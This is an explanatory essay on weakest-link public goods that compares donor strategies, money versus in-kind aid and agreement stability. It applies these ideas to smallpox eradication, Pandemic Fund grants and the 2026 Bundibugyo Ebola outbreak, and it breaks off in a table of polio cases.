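All nine parties would still gain from a higher level of the public good if they could share the cost properly. Each of the eight recipients values another unit at 1, so together with the donor they value it at about 20. Providing it costs 9, one unit from each party. The donor refuses because the recipients would spend a third of its money on something else. If it could be sure that every unit it gave would add to what the recipients already spend on the public good, its price would be 9 and it would pay.

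Recipients are seldom equally weak in practice, which makes it easier for a donor to start helping. Raising the weakest recipient costs the donor 2.5 per unit until that recipient matches the next weakest. The donor must then raise both, at 4 per unit, then three at 5.5, and so on. Help may therefore be worth the cost at first but stop being so well before the recipients reach the level the donor would like.

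### When several donors could pay

Now suppose there are two donors with 8.25 each and a single recipient with 1.75. Either donor would gain by giving the 2.25 alone, but would gain more if the other gave it instead. With the gift fixed at 2.25 and a at 2/3, one donor's utility is as follows.

| This donor | The other donor | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Pays half | Pays half | 3.17 |
| Pays all | Pays nothing | 2.87 |
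| Pays nothing | Pays all | 3.41 |
| Pays nothing | Pays nothing | 2.13 |

A donor does best to pay nothing if it expects the other donor to pay, and to pay if it expects the other to refuse. Game theorists call this the game of chicken. If each donor is certain that the other will pay, the recipient gets nothing. Free riding is possible here because the donors' payments add up, which makes the aid a summation good among the donors even though the dyke it funds is not one.

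With eight recipients, neither donor would pay alone, because another unit would cost it 13 and be worth 12.1. If they split the cost of helping the recipients, each would pay 7 (1 for its own contribution and 6 for the recipients), and both would gain. Splitting the cost would benefit both donors with as many as 14 recipients, but only if each could rely on the other to pay its half.

Caparrós and Finus (2016) model such agreements in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*. Countries first decide whether to join. Members then choose the contribution level best for them jointly, each outsider chooses the level best for itself, and the lowest choice sets the level for everyone. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

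Identical countries don't need an agreement, because they already want the same level. When countries differ and cannot pay one another, no agreement that raises the level is stable, because it has to include the country that wants the lowest level, and that country would do better to leave. With payments, there is always at least one stable agreement that raises the level and leaves every country better off than with no agreement. Each member receives what it would have had by leaving, plus a share of any remaining surplus.

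In this calculation, unlike the earlier one, wealth does not affect how much a country wants to contribute, so an unconditional gift would change nothing. The payments are part of a bargain that compensates members for contributing more than they would choose to alone. The finding therefore supports paying reluctant contributors only if they can be held to that bargain.

One of Caparrós and Finus's examples has four countries. Providing the public good at level Q costs each country Q²/2 and gives it a benefit of b(10Q − Q²/2), where b differs between countries. An agreement among all four sets the level at 8.57. The last column shows what each country gains, before any payments, by staying in the agreement rather than leaving while the other three continue it.

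| Country | b | Level it prefers alone | Gain from staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8.00 | −0.82 |
| 2 | 5 | 8.33 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.33 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 10 | 9.09 | +2.54 |

Country 4 gains enough to compensate the other three, with about 1.4 left over. Without country 4, the other three could not hold an agreement together, because their combined gain would fall short by 0.06. More generally, Caparrós and Finus find that the most favourable arrangement is a group of weak countries that want similar levels just below the average, plus one country that wants far more than the rest. The strong country then has no reason to hold back in the hope that another will pay.

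Agreements may be easiest to sustain where they achieve least, which economists call the paradox of cooperation. If the weakest country already wants nearly as much of the public good as the others, it needs little compensation, but an agreement also adds little because the level without one is nearly high enough. According to Caparrós and Finus, the paradox does not always hold. Concentrating the strong interest in one country instead of several makes an agreement more stable without reducing what it achieves.

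These calculations also assume that countries reach the best available equilibrium, and experiments suggest that real groups may not. Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025) let players in a weakest-link game form institutions to govern their contributions. The players did so and contributed more as a result, but still less than the best outcome required. Group size may be a harder obstacle. In other experiments, Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) found that institutions to enforce cooperation almost never formed when groups grew from four people to eight or twelve. This is a reason to look for a few large donors rather than many small ones.

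### When costs are hidden

All these calculations assume that each party knows what the others can afford. In practice, a country may not know what disease surveillance costs its neighbour, or what the neighbour's government would have to give up to pay for it.

Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link" Aggregator Function* (2011) shows why this makes everyone contribute less. An extra unit of effort is useful only if all the others contribute at least as much, so each party discounts the value of that effort by the probability that they will. A party with low costs therefore contributes less in case another party's costs are high, and the others contribute less partly because they expect it to do so.

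In one of their examples, a level G of the public good is worth G − G²/2 to each party, so a party whose cost is c per unit would ideally choose a level of 1 − c. If costs range from 0 to 1 and average one-third,* their formulas give these average levels of the public good in the best equilibrium.

| Number of parties | Costs known to all | Costs hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0 |

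(*The probability that a party's cost is below c is √c.)

With three parties, uncertainty about one another's costs is enough to stop everyone from contributing, although all three would contribute something if they knew those costs.

Lowering one party's costs can therefore lead it to contribute more, and lead the others to contribute more because they have less reason to doubt that it will do its part. In the two-party version of the example, if the recipient's average cost falls from one-half to one-third, a donor whose own cost is 0.25 raises its contribution from 0.29 to 0.50. *On the voluntary provision of “weakest-link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) confirms that an improvement in even one player's costs benefits everyone, and proposes technology transfer as a way to achieve it.

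But they also find that technology transfer may be futile unless a party's cost, divided by the chance that everyone else's cost is lower, rises with the cost itself. In the three-party example this ratio is always 1, so the condition fails. A donor may therefore get no response to a small improvement, even where a large one would have persuaded everyone to contribute.

Talking costs less than transferring technology, and it works if the messages are precise enough. When parties can state their exact costs, telling the truth is an equilibrium. A party that overstates its costs risks a lower level of the public good than it wants, and one that understates them only leads the others to contribute more than it will match. When parties can say only that conditions are favourable or unfavourable, each has a reason to claim that they are favourable, because the others would contribute more if they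 believed it, so the claim is not credible. A donor would do better to ask for a detailed account of the recipient's costs than for a general assurance that the recipient can do its part.

### Smallpox eradication

The calculation clearly favored helping in the case of smallpox. As long as the disease survived anywhere, other countries had to keep vaccinating against it, which was their version of Brooks's inner wall. Most of the savings from eradication came from ending that vaccination, and they depended on the last country to eliminate the disease, which was Somalia in 1977.

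According to the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, the campaign to eradicate smallpox cost about $23 million a year between 1967 and 1979. International donors paid $98 million, about a third of the total, and the countries where the disease was endemic paid the other $200 million. Because the United States no longer has to vaccinate against smallpox or treat it, every 26 days it saves as much as it contributed to the whole campaign.

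At that rate, it would probably have paid the United States to finance the whole campaign alone. Even if its contribution was only a tenth of the donors' money, its savings would have covered the full $298 million in a little over two years. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) puts the ratio of benefits to costs for the world at more than 400 to 1.

The campaign was nevertheless short of money throughout. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of the World Health Organization's official history, describes potential donors' response as "never adequate". The organization's own regular budget for smallpox seldom exceeded $2.4 million a year after adjusting for inflation. Field staff had to economize even when eradication seemed close, and success remained uncertain until shortly before the last cases.

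Uncertainty alone does not justify such caution. With benefits 400 times the cost, even a 1 per cent chance of success would have given an expected benefit of four times the cost. Barrett finds the shortage puzzling, because theory suggests that free riding should not have been a problem either among the countries that had to eliminate the disease or among those that had to help them. In the game of chicken above, a donor that is sure nobody else will pay does best to pay.

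Donors were apparently not sure of that. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* summarizes Barrett's explanation that each rich country expected it could hold back and let another pay. There was also no strong lobby pressing governments to pay for eradication.

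## Choosing between money and direct provision

A donor can help by sending money or by providing part of the public good itself. Direct provision, also called an in-kind transfer, may consist of staff, equipment or software for testing AI models. In 2003, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent medical teams to Asia to help contain SARS, then a new respiratory disease.

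The main argument for money is that recipients usually know more than donors about their own needs and costs. In standard economic theory, people generally do at least as well with cash as with goods of the same value, according to a VoxEU column on welfare states. Kanbur and Sandler describe a scheme in which rich countries would pay into a common pool that adds to a poor country's general budget, instead of choosing projects to suit their own interests. Only countries with good policies would qualify.

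The main argument against giving money is fungibility, meaning that the recipient can divert it to other uses. Donors often provide goods directly to prevent this, but the recipient can still stop paying for whatever the donor now supplies and spend the savings elsewhere.

### When direct provision works like money

In the earlier example, the donor has 8.25, the recipient has 1.75, and the donor's best gift is 2.25. The next table compares giving the 2.25 as money with spending it directly on the recipient's stretch of dyke.

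| | No help | 2.25 in money | 2.25 of dyke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor builds on the recipient's stretch | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Recipient builds on its own stretch | 1.17 | 2.67 | 0.42 |
| Height of the recipient's stretch | 1.17 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Recipient's consumption | 0.58 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

When the donor builds, the recipient cuts its own work from 1.17 to 0.42 and keeps the 0.75 it saves, the same amount it would have kept from a cash gift. The donor's 2.25 units of dyke therefore raise the stretch by only 1.5.

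Money and direct provision differ in effect only if the donor provides more than the recipient would have bought with the same money. A recipient with wealth p that receives h units of dyke wants a(p + h) units in total. It adds the difference if h is smaller than that, and otherwise adds nothing, so the level is h. When a is 2/3, the two forms differ only if the gift is worth more than twice the recipient's own wealth.

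Lei and colleagues derive three cases from this. The donor gives nothing if the recipient owns more than a/(1 + a) of their joint wealth, the same threshold as for money. The donor pays for everything if the recipient owns less than 1 − (2a/(1 + a))^a. Between these limits, the donor and the recipient share the cost of the recipient's stretch. The second formula holds when a is above about 0.26. For a = 2/3, the cases are as follows.

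| Recipient's share of joint wealth | Who pays for the recipient's stretch | Level compared with a gift of money |
|---|---|---|
| Above 40% | Recipient alone | Same |
| 14% to 40% | Both | Same |
| Below 14% | Donor alone | Higher |

Suppose the donor has 9 and the recipient has 1. The best gift is worth 3 in either form. If the donor gives money, the recipient spends 2.67 on the dyke and adds 0.33 to its consumption. If the donor builds 3 units of the dyke directly, the recipient cannot shift any of the gift to consumption, because it has no contribution of its own to cut. Compared with giving money, this leaves the donor about 4 per cent better off and the recipient about 2 per cent worse off.

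Direct provision can also mean supplying equipment that makes local work more productive. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2023) tested this in an experiment where outside donors could raise the return on a public good that other people provided. The donors gave enough to raise it, but the providers' contributions did not rise significantly. Better equipment alone may not get people to contribute more.

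### Vicary and Sandler's comparison

*Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) is the standard theoretical treatment of this choice. In its model, each party can contribute in its own territory and in the other's, and the lower of the two territories' totals sets the level of the public good for both. The parties first make any money transfers, then choose their contributions at the same time.

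*Weaker-link公共財の自発的供給下における個人間資金移転の効果* (Nakagawa 2005), a Kyoto University thesis, describes two kinds of equilibrium in this game. In the first, the donor contributes in both territories, while in the second, each party contributes only at home, in equal amounts. If a gift of money is so small that the donor still contributes in both territories, it changes nothing, because the donor contributes less in the recipient's territory. But if the parties produce the good at the same cost, a gift that moves them to the second kind of equilibrium makes both better off.

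For example, in one equilibrium for the same pair as before, the donor builds 2.75 on each stretch and the recipient builds nothing. The next table shows what happens if the donor instead gives the recipient the 2.75 as money before any building starts.

| | Donor builds 2.75 for the recipient | Donor gives 2.75 in money |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | 2.75 | 3.00 |
| Donor's consumption | 2.75 | 2.50 |
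| Recipient's consumption | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| Donor's utility | 2.75 | 2.82 |
| Recipient's utility | 2.37 | 2.38 |

A donor that builds both stretches pays 2 for each extra unit of protection, so it stops at 2.75, where another unit is worth 2 to it. A recipient with money of its own is willing to build higher because it pays only 1 per unit, with the donor raising its own stretch to match.

In Lei and colleagues' model, the two forms give the same result for this pair because the order of moves is different. The donor first builds its part of the recipient's stretch and stops at 2.25, so the recipient knows that the rest is up to it. A donor that provides equipment can get some of the benefit of giving money by fixing the amount in advance and not making up any shortfall later.

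Caparrós and Finus observe that in-kind transfers basically turn a weakest-link good into a summation good. The donor's work adds to the recipient's own on the recipient's part of the task, so the recipient can leave that work to the donor. Direct provision can therefore bring back the free riding that the weakest-link rule was supposed to prevent.

### Who can produce the good more cheaply

Vicary and Sandler's result changes if the two parties have different costs. Caparrós and Finus note that the case for money is stronger when the recipient produces the good more cheaply than the donor. According to Nakagawa, moving from direct provision to money no longer benefits both parties if the recipient's costs are sufficiently higher than the donor's.

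A donor can estimate whether money or direct provision is cheaper from three numbers: the recipient's cost per unit (q), the donor's cost of doing the same work there (d), and the fraction of extra money that the recipient would spend on the good (f). Raising the recipient's contribution by one unit costs the donor q/f if it gives money. Direct provision costs d/f if the recipient cuts its own spending in response, but only d if the recipient had no spending to cut. In the following invented figures, d is $100 and f is two-thirds.

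| Recipient's cost per unit | Money | Direct, if the recipient cuts back | Direct, if it had nothing to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $90 | $150 | $100 |
| $80 | $120 | $150 | $100 |
| $120 | $180 | $150 | $100 |

In either case, money is cheaper at $60 and direct provision is cheaper at $120. At $80, the cheaper option depends on whether the recipient was already paying for part of the work. Donors should count the full cost of their own staff, including travel and time spent learning local conditions.

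### A laboratory comparison

Lei and colleagues tested the two forms of help on 140 students at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Each student played 30 rounds with the same anonymous partner. Each pair received 10 units per round, split 6.25 to 3.75 in some pairs (mild inequality) and 8.25 to 1.75 in others (strong inequality). In each round, each partner first chose how much to give the other, and then how much to put into their own side of a weakest-link good.

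In some pairs the donor could give only money, and in others only direct contributions to the partner's side. The donor could not attach conditions to either. Because contributions had to be whole units, the predicted level was 3 rather than the 2.67 predicted when fractions are allowed. To reach it, the richer student had to give 1 unit under mild inequality and 3 under strong inequality. In theory, the form of help should not have mattered.

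The averages below cover rounds 11 to 30, after the students had some practice. Net help is what the richer partner gave minus what the poorer one gave back.

| Inequality | Form of help | Pairs | Net help | Public good | Donor's earnings | Recipient's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Money | 18 | 0.89 | 2.42 | 23.5 | 22.0 |
| Mild | Direct | 10 | 0.94 | 2.20 | 22.1 | 20.3 |
| Strong | Money | 11 | 2.82 | 2.46 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
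| Strong | Direct | 11 | 2.73 | 2.77 | 25.7 | 23.1 |
| Predicted | Either | | 1 or 3 | 3.00 | 27 | 25 |

Donors and recipients both did better with money when inequality was mild and with direct provision when it was strong. The amount of help hardly differed between the two forms, so it can't explain this pattern.

To explain the shortfall, Lei and colleagues split it into wasted effort and overconsumption. If one side receives 3 units and the other 2, the level of the public good is 2 and one unit is wasted. Overconsumption is whatever either partner consumes beyond the predicted amount. A unit of the good takes one unit from each side, so each missing unit corresponds to two units of waste and overconsumption combined. The next table shows how direct provision changed each part compared with the same amount of help given as money.

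| | Mild inequality | Strong inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted effort | +0.32 | −0.06 |
| Donor's overconsumption | +0.22 | −0.24 |
| Recipient's overconsumption | +0.10 | −0.33 |
| Effect on the public good | −0.32 | +0.31 |

Under mild inequality, waste accounted for half of the difference. The recipient's side was supposed to get 1 unit from the donor and 2 from the recipient, so the two students had to coordinate on that side as well as between the sides. With money, the recipient alone decided how much that side received.

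Under strong inequality, the recipient had almost nothing to add, and the donor was supposed to fund the recipient's whole contribution. This left little to coordinate, and the difference in waste between money and direct provision was not statistically significant. The advantage of direct provision was that recipients could not consume the gift. When given money, they were supposed to put 3 of their 4.75 units into the public good, but many kept more than they should have.

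Another 20 pairs could choose the form of help in each round. Under mild inequality, donors helped directly 212 times and gave money 67 times, although rounds with direct help produced a lower level (by about 0.24) and lower earnings for both partners. Under strong inequality, they helped directly 264 times and gave money 34 times, and direct help produced a higher level. None of them gave money in the last ten rounds.

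Lei and colleagues suspect that donors liked to control how the recipient used their help. An experiment in urban Mozambique supports this. Batista, Silverman and Yang (2013) asked people to share something with the person closest to them outside their household. Participants gave more when goods were an option than when they could give only cash, and their answers afterwards suggested that they wanted to control what the other person did with the gift. Donors' preference for direct provision is therefore weak evidence that it works better than giving money.

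### What the experiment leaves open

Lei and colleagues present their experiment as a test of a mathematical theory and acknowledge that it does not capture the complexity of international politics. A single student represented each country, so no ministries competed for the money and no officials could steal it. Both students produced the good at the same cost, and direct help always gave the recipient exactly what it needed. The fixed pairing of students is a less serious limitation, because two further sessions with changing partners under strong inequality gave similar results.

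The experiment also had only two levels of inequality, so it cannot establish the level at which direct provision becomes the better choice. It also had no pairs without help for comparison. According to the payoff table, a donor under mild inequality would have earned 25 without giving help if both partners had coordinated perfectly, which is more than donors earned on average with either form of help. Under strong inequality, the donor would have earned only 19 in the same case, so help was clearly worth giving.

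The students fell short of the predicted level in every version, perhaps partly because they chose their contributions at the same time. Harrison and Hirshleifer's subjects also made only partial progress towards the best outcome when they submitted sealed bids instead of moving in turn. In *Conditional cooperation in two public goods games*, Croson, Fatas and Neugebauer found that people in weakest-link games match the lowest contribution among the others. A donor might therefore reduce waste by finishing its own part first, where the recipient can see it. This is only an inference, because Harrison and Hirshleifer compared aggregation rules, not forms of aid.

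### A rule for choosing

A donor should usually give money if the recipient wants the good, knows how to produce it and can do so at a cost similar to or lower than the donor's. The donor should provide the good directly if the recipient would otherwise provide almost none, or if the recipient's costs are much higher. Three complications can change the answer.

Providing goods directly adds little if the recipient would have bought them anyway. If a health ministry has already budgeted for ten microscopes and a donor supplies ten, the ministry can spend the savings on something else, and the laboratories end up no better equipped. The donor should look at what the recipient bought in earlier years and what it plans to buy, and count only goods beyond that as a contribution. If the overlap is large, the donor may as well send money and save the cost of shipping.

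Skills are harder to supply in either form. Donors cannot ship them like equipment, and money doesn't buy them quickly where few local people have them. Nakagawa gives the example of tuberculosis drugs, which reached developing countries without adequate health services. Patients often stopped treatment early, and the disease did not decline. Donors in such cases have to work alongside local staff long enough to train them, especially in fields like nuclear safety, where much of the experts' knowledge is unwritten.

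This kind of preparation can cost more than the public good itself. Arce and Sandler cite World Bank estimates from around 2000 that donors spent about $11 billion preparing countries to use international public goods and roughly $5 billion producing the goods.

The third complication is the need for upkeep, which conflicts with the advice about microscopes. A gift is least likely to replace local spending if the recipient would never have bought it, but a recipient has little reason to maintain something it didn't want. Even services that people want can collapse when the money stops. Arce and Sandler report that epidemics of diphtheria, polio and other diseases spread through the former Soviet bloc within a year of the Soviet Union's collapse, because health services had lost their funding.

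Before choosing to provide equipment, a donor should work out who will pay to run it. Suppose a laboratory costs $300,000, lasts ten years and needs $50,000 a year for staff and supplies. If the donor pays the running costs for three years, then leaves and the laboratory closes, the donor has spent $450,000, or $150,000 per year of surveillance. If the donor pays the running costs for all ten years, the total is $800,000, or $80,000 per year. A donor that can afford only $450,000 might do better to pay for nine years of staff and supplies at an existing laboratory.

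## What aid for disease surveillance has bought

Disease surveillance has long been the standard example of a weakest-link good, and donors now have a record to check. The work has four stages. Someone, often a nurse or village health worker, notices an unusual cluster of illness. A laboratory tests samples to identify the cause. Officials report the result to the health ministry and the World Health Organization (WHO). Responders then isolate patients, trace their contacts and warn the public.

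Each stage of surveillance depends on the one before it. If noticing, reporting and responding each work 90 per cent of the time but testing works only 30 per cent of the time, the whole system works about 22 per cent of the time. Perfecting the other three stages would raise that to 30 per cent, but doubling testing's success rate to 60 per cent would raise it to 44 per cent. A donor therefore has to find the weakest stage as well as the weakest country.

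### What every state has to do

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds 196 states, set minimum standards for disease surveillance. A government must assess reports of a serious health event within 48 hours, and must notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that the event may endanger other countries. It must also maintain "core capacities" such as laboratories, trained staff and health controls at ports and airports. The regulations carry no penalties for breaking them, and a government that reports promptly may face travel and trade restrictions as a result.

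Every state scores its own capacities once a year. It can also invite a Joint External Evaluation, in which a visiting team rates 56 indicators from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (capacity the country can sustain). Governments can easily overrate themselves in the self-assessment and can decline the external evaluation. Researchers usually average the scores, which treats surveillance as a summation good. A country that scores 5 for noticing, reporting and responding but 1 for testing averages 4, even though it cannot identify an outbreak.

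Published scores may still help by showing governments what their neighbours are doing. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, treat disease control as a weakest-link game. They describe experiments in which each member of a group of eight chose a number from 1 to 7. Everyone earned 130 if all chose 7. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10, and choosing 1 guaranteed 70. Over the rounds, the average choice fell below 2. All the players could have chosen 7, but they didn't trust one another to do so.

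The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO member states adopted in May 2025, is meant to give countries another reason to report. The WHO describes it as legally binding, but governments cannot sign it until they settle an annex on pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Negotiators missed their first deadline of May 2026 and now aim to have the annex ready for May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). In September 2026 they were still discussing which pathogens it should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

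### Where the money went

In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that preparing for pandemics would cost the world about $31 billion a year, and that international funding needed to rise by about $10.5 billion a year. Both figures cover more than surveillance. Governments set up the Pandemic Fund that year to fill part of the gap with grants to low- and middle-income countries.

| Funding round | Grants |
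|---|---|
| First, 2023 | $338 million |
| Second, 2024 | $547 million, including $129 million rushed to countries with mpox |
| Third, February 2026 | $500 million |
| Fourth, opened April 2026 | Open to 15 countries |

The second-round figures come from the World Bank's *Pandemic Fund allocates second round of grants*. DevelopmentAid's *The Pandemic Fund announces third round of funding* gives a total of $885 million for the first two rounds, and the first-round figure is that total minus the second-round amount. By early 2026 the Pandemic Fund had awarded $1.4 billion over three years, less than 5 per cent of the estimated international funding gap (Pandemic Fund, 2026). Countries had asked for more than six times what was available.

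The fund prefers a larger number, $11.5 billion, which adds to its grants $4.0 billion that recipient governments promised from their own budgets and $6.1 billion from development banks and other international partners. On this count, each dollar of grants appears to have attracted seven more. But some of those governments and banks would have spent the money on health anyway, like the ministry that had already budgeted for its microscopes. If only a fifth of the added $10.1 billion was new, each dollar of grants attracted about $1.40.

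A donor that took the weakest-link argument literally would concentrate on the countries with the least capacity. The Pandemic Fund reports that in its third round Mexico and Türkiye received about $25 million each, as much as Somalia and more than South Sudan. Nearly half of all the grants did go to sub-Saharan Africa. The fourth round is closer to the theory, because the fund's *Call for Proposals* restricts it to countries with the greatest gaps and risks that had never received a grant of their own.

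The fund reports that its first two rounds produced 353 new or upgraded laboratories, more than 400 improved systems for transporting samples, and almost 90,000 community health workers trained to spot early warnings. The people running 71 per cent of projects reported better detection. None of this establishes that countries now find outbreaks sooner than they would have without the money. The fund also reports a sixfold rise in use of the "7-1-7" target, which gives a country seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to report it and seven days to complete the first response. Countries that use the target have agreed to time themselves, which is a useful start, but they may still be slow.

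### An outbreak caught and an outbreak missed

In August 2012, health workers in Isiro, in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, detected Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola with no licensed vaccine or treatment. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already had staff in the country and got a field laboratory to Isiro within days, and contact tracing began soon afterwards. The outbreak ended in November after 59 cases and 34 deaths, without the need for an emergency appeal. *Ebola Containment in Central and West Africa* (del Olmo Suárez-Llanos, García-Vaz and Diago Navarro, 2026) describes this as the clearest example of aided surveillance working.

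In 2026 the same virus appeared in Ituri, another north-eastern province. Most of the early dates below come from Think Global Health (2026), and the October count comes from WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February to early April | Estimates of when the first person caught the virus |
| 24 April | A nurse in the city of Bunia, the first known suspected case, develops symptoms |
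| 5 May | The WHO receives an alert |
| 15 May | A laboratory confirms the virus; Congo already has 246 suspected cases and 65 deaths |
| 17 May | The WHO declares an international emergency |
| 6 October | Congo has 8,728 confirmed cases and 4,205 deaths |

The outbreak had 246 suspected cases when health authorities announced it, more than any earlier Ebola outbreak had when it was announced. Growing from one case to 246 takes about eight doublings. Cases therefore doubled every five or six days if the first infection was on 1 April, as the CDC originally estimated, or about every 13 days if it was on 1 February. The February date seems more likely, since the West African epidemic of 2014 took about six months to reach a similar size. At the slower rate, if the virus had been confirmed four weeks sooner, the response would have started with about 55 suspected cases, although some suspected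 cases in any such count turn out not to be Ebola.

The response also went badly after the virus was identified. *Characteristics and Monitoring of the 2026 Outbreak of Ebola Disease* (Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) found that in August responders were still missing their targets for case alerts, contact tracing, testing, isolation and safe burials. Earlier detection would have given them fewer patients but would not have guaranteed a result like Isiro's.

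### Whether the aid cuts caused the delay

In 2025 the US government dismantled its aid agency, USAID, and ended about 83 per cent of the agency's programmes. In January 2026 the US left the WHO. Many health experts blamed these decisions for the late discovery in Ituri.

The best evidence for their view is that the United States used to fund the stages that failed. Michigan Public's *U.S. aid cuts may have delayed detecting this Ebola outbreak* (2026) reports that US programmes trained Congolese health workers to store and ship samples, and sometimes helped fly them out. In 2026, samples from Ituri had to travel more than 600 miles to Kinshasa, and some deteriorated because they were packed badly. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organization, worked in five of Ituri's health zones before the cuts and in only two of them afterwards. The State Department denies that the changes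 to USAID harmed the country's ability to respond to Ebola.

USAID's total spending in Congo fell from about $1.2 billion in fiscal 2024 to $715 million in fiscal 2025, with only $67 million in the final quarter. These figures cover every kind of aid, so they don't show how much surveillance funding changed. In *The cost of blind spots*, Mirugwe (2026) knows of no published data on which surveillance activities in eastern Congo stopped, and calls the case against the cuts circumstantial.

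Other causes clearly contributed. The standard field tests could not reliably detect Bundibugyo virus, so a fully funded clinic using them might also have got a negative result. MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) traces this gap to the design of Ebola surveillance. Fighting in Ituri had also intensified. In 2018, when US programmes were intact, an outbreak of the more common Zaire species began in the same part of Congo and reached 3,481 cases, even though responders had a vaccine.

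Two outbreaks in 2025 also count against a simple explanation. The Rift Valley Dispatch's *This Ebola Outbreak Is a Nightmare. Are Aid Cuts to Blame?* points out that both began after worldwide funding for surveillance and emergency response had fallen, by 22 per cent on one estimate, yet responders contained them. Equipment and trained people don't disappear as soon as funding stops, so the damage from a cut may take a year or more to show.

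Mirugwe compares the 2026 delay with outbreaks in the WHO's African region between 2017 and 2019, which took a median of 8 days to detect, and concludes that it was well outside the usual range. Whether it was depends on the starting date. A quarter of the earlier outbreaks took 28 days or longer to detect, so the 34 days from 1 April to the alert on 5 May would be slow but not extraordinary, while the 93 days from 1 February would be far worse. The cuts probably lengthened the delay, since they fell on work that then went wrong, but nobody can yet say whether they added days or months.

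The effect of the United States leaving the WHO is harder to isolate. The CDC said it heard about the outbreak only on 14 May, the day before the announcement. According to the NPR report that Michigan Public republished, the United States would normally have known sooner. Some experts pointed to its withdrawal from the WHO and its cuts to foreign aid as possible reasons for the delay. If the withdrawal contributed, it weakened the country's own early warning.

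### Whether preparedness scores predict results

Uganda confirmed its first case on the day Congo declared its outbreak. Uganda had recorded only 20 cases when its outbreak ended in August. *National Ebola preparedness policy architecture and health system readiness* (Osborne, Vandi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two countries' plans and evaluations.

| | Uganda | Congo |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score in the 2023 external evaluation, out of 5 | 2.75 | 1.63 |
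| Recommended components covered by national plans and laws | 47 of 52 | 38 of 52 |
| Confirmed cases | 20 | 7,890 by 23 September |

The gap in scores is consistent across indicators (the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean difference is 0.83 to 1.42). Neither country had a vaccine, so vaccines cannot explain the difference in cases. Congo's response plan, written after the outbreak began, was detailed, which suggests that the country lacked standing capacity more than the ability to plan.

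Even so, a comparison of two countries can't separate capacity from everything else that differs between them. The virus spread undetected in Congo and reached Uganda mainly through travellers, who accounted for 14 of Uganda's first 19 cases. Uganda also had no war in the affected area. Osborne and colleagues say that a review of documents cannot establish what caused the difference. They had to rebuild their review after failing to trace 22 of the 58 sources in its first version to any published document. Good scores have also not always meant early detection in Uganda. In 2022 the country was late to discover an outbreak of Sudan virus and had 164 cases before containing it.

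COVID-19 was a larger test of preparedness scores, which predicted outcomes poorly. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, a ranking by outside researchers, had put the United States first and the United Kingdom second, but both went on to have high death rates. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries and found no meaningful link between the main preparedness scores and rates of infection or death among the infected. Trust in government and in other people better predicted low infection rates.

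A later analysis by Ledesma and colleagues (2023), some of whom had helped to produce the index, gave it some support. Countries with good surveillance record more of their deaths, and rich countries have older populations, so raw death counts make prepared countries look worse than they are. After adjusting for both, the researchers found fewer excess deaths in countries with higher scores.

The COVID-19 results are only partly relevant to a donor interested in surveillance. By the time the disease reached most countries, people already knew about it, and the outcome depended on whether governments acted and people co-operated. Aid can fund laboratories much more easily than it can build trust. The scores may be a fair guide to whether a country can find an outbreak, but a poor one to what it will do next.

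### The price of paying late

By late September 2026, governments and institutions had committed about $2.9 billion in money and goods to the Ebola response, including $886 million from the United States, according to Africa CDC's *G20+ Mobilises U.S.$2.9 Billion for Ebola Response* (2026). That is about twice what the Pandemic Fund had awarded for preparedness in 128 countries over its first three rounds. The fund also had to divert attention to the emergency, and in June its board made up to $220.6 million available for the response, as allAfrica's *Pandemic Fund Announces Emergency Funding for Ebola Response* (2026) reports.

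If good surveillance in eastern Congo cost an extra $100 million a year, an invented figure, it would pay for itself in savings on emergency response by preventing one epidemic of this size every 29 years. The United States could pay the full amount and break even by avoiding one bill of $886 million about every nine years. These calculations place no value on preventing deaths, of which this epidemic caused 4,205.

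Donors nevertheless find it easier to pay once an emergency has begun. They pledged roughly $1.9 billion within about six weeks of the emergency declaration in May. del Olmo Suárez-Llanos and colleagues attribute this to how budgets work, since a programme that prevented an epidemic looks the same in the accounts as one that was never needed, because no epidemic occurs in either case. After the West African epidemic, aid to the three countries at its centre fell quickly. Average yearly health aid from France, Germany and the United Kingdom to those three countries plus Congo and Uganda was 31 per cent lower in 2020–2024 than in 2012–2019.

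The game of chicken among donors may add to the problem. Before an outbreak, each donor can hope that another will pay for the laboratory, but once people are dying, others can see who refuses. Even then, emergency pledges are less dependable than they sound. In May, Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, complained that early pledges had shrunk from $500 million to $290 million within a week.

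### Polio's last two countries

The campaign to eradicate polio began in 1988 and has cost more than $20 billion. Two of the three types of wild poliovirus are gone, and the third circulates continuously only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The figures below come from three 2026 Xinhua reports: *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026* and *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026*.

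| | Cases in 2025 | Cases in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 21 | 42 by 23 October |
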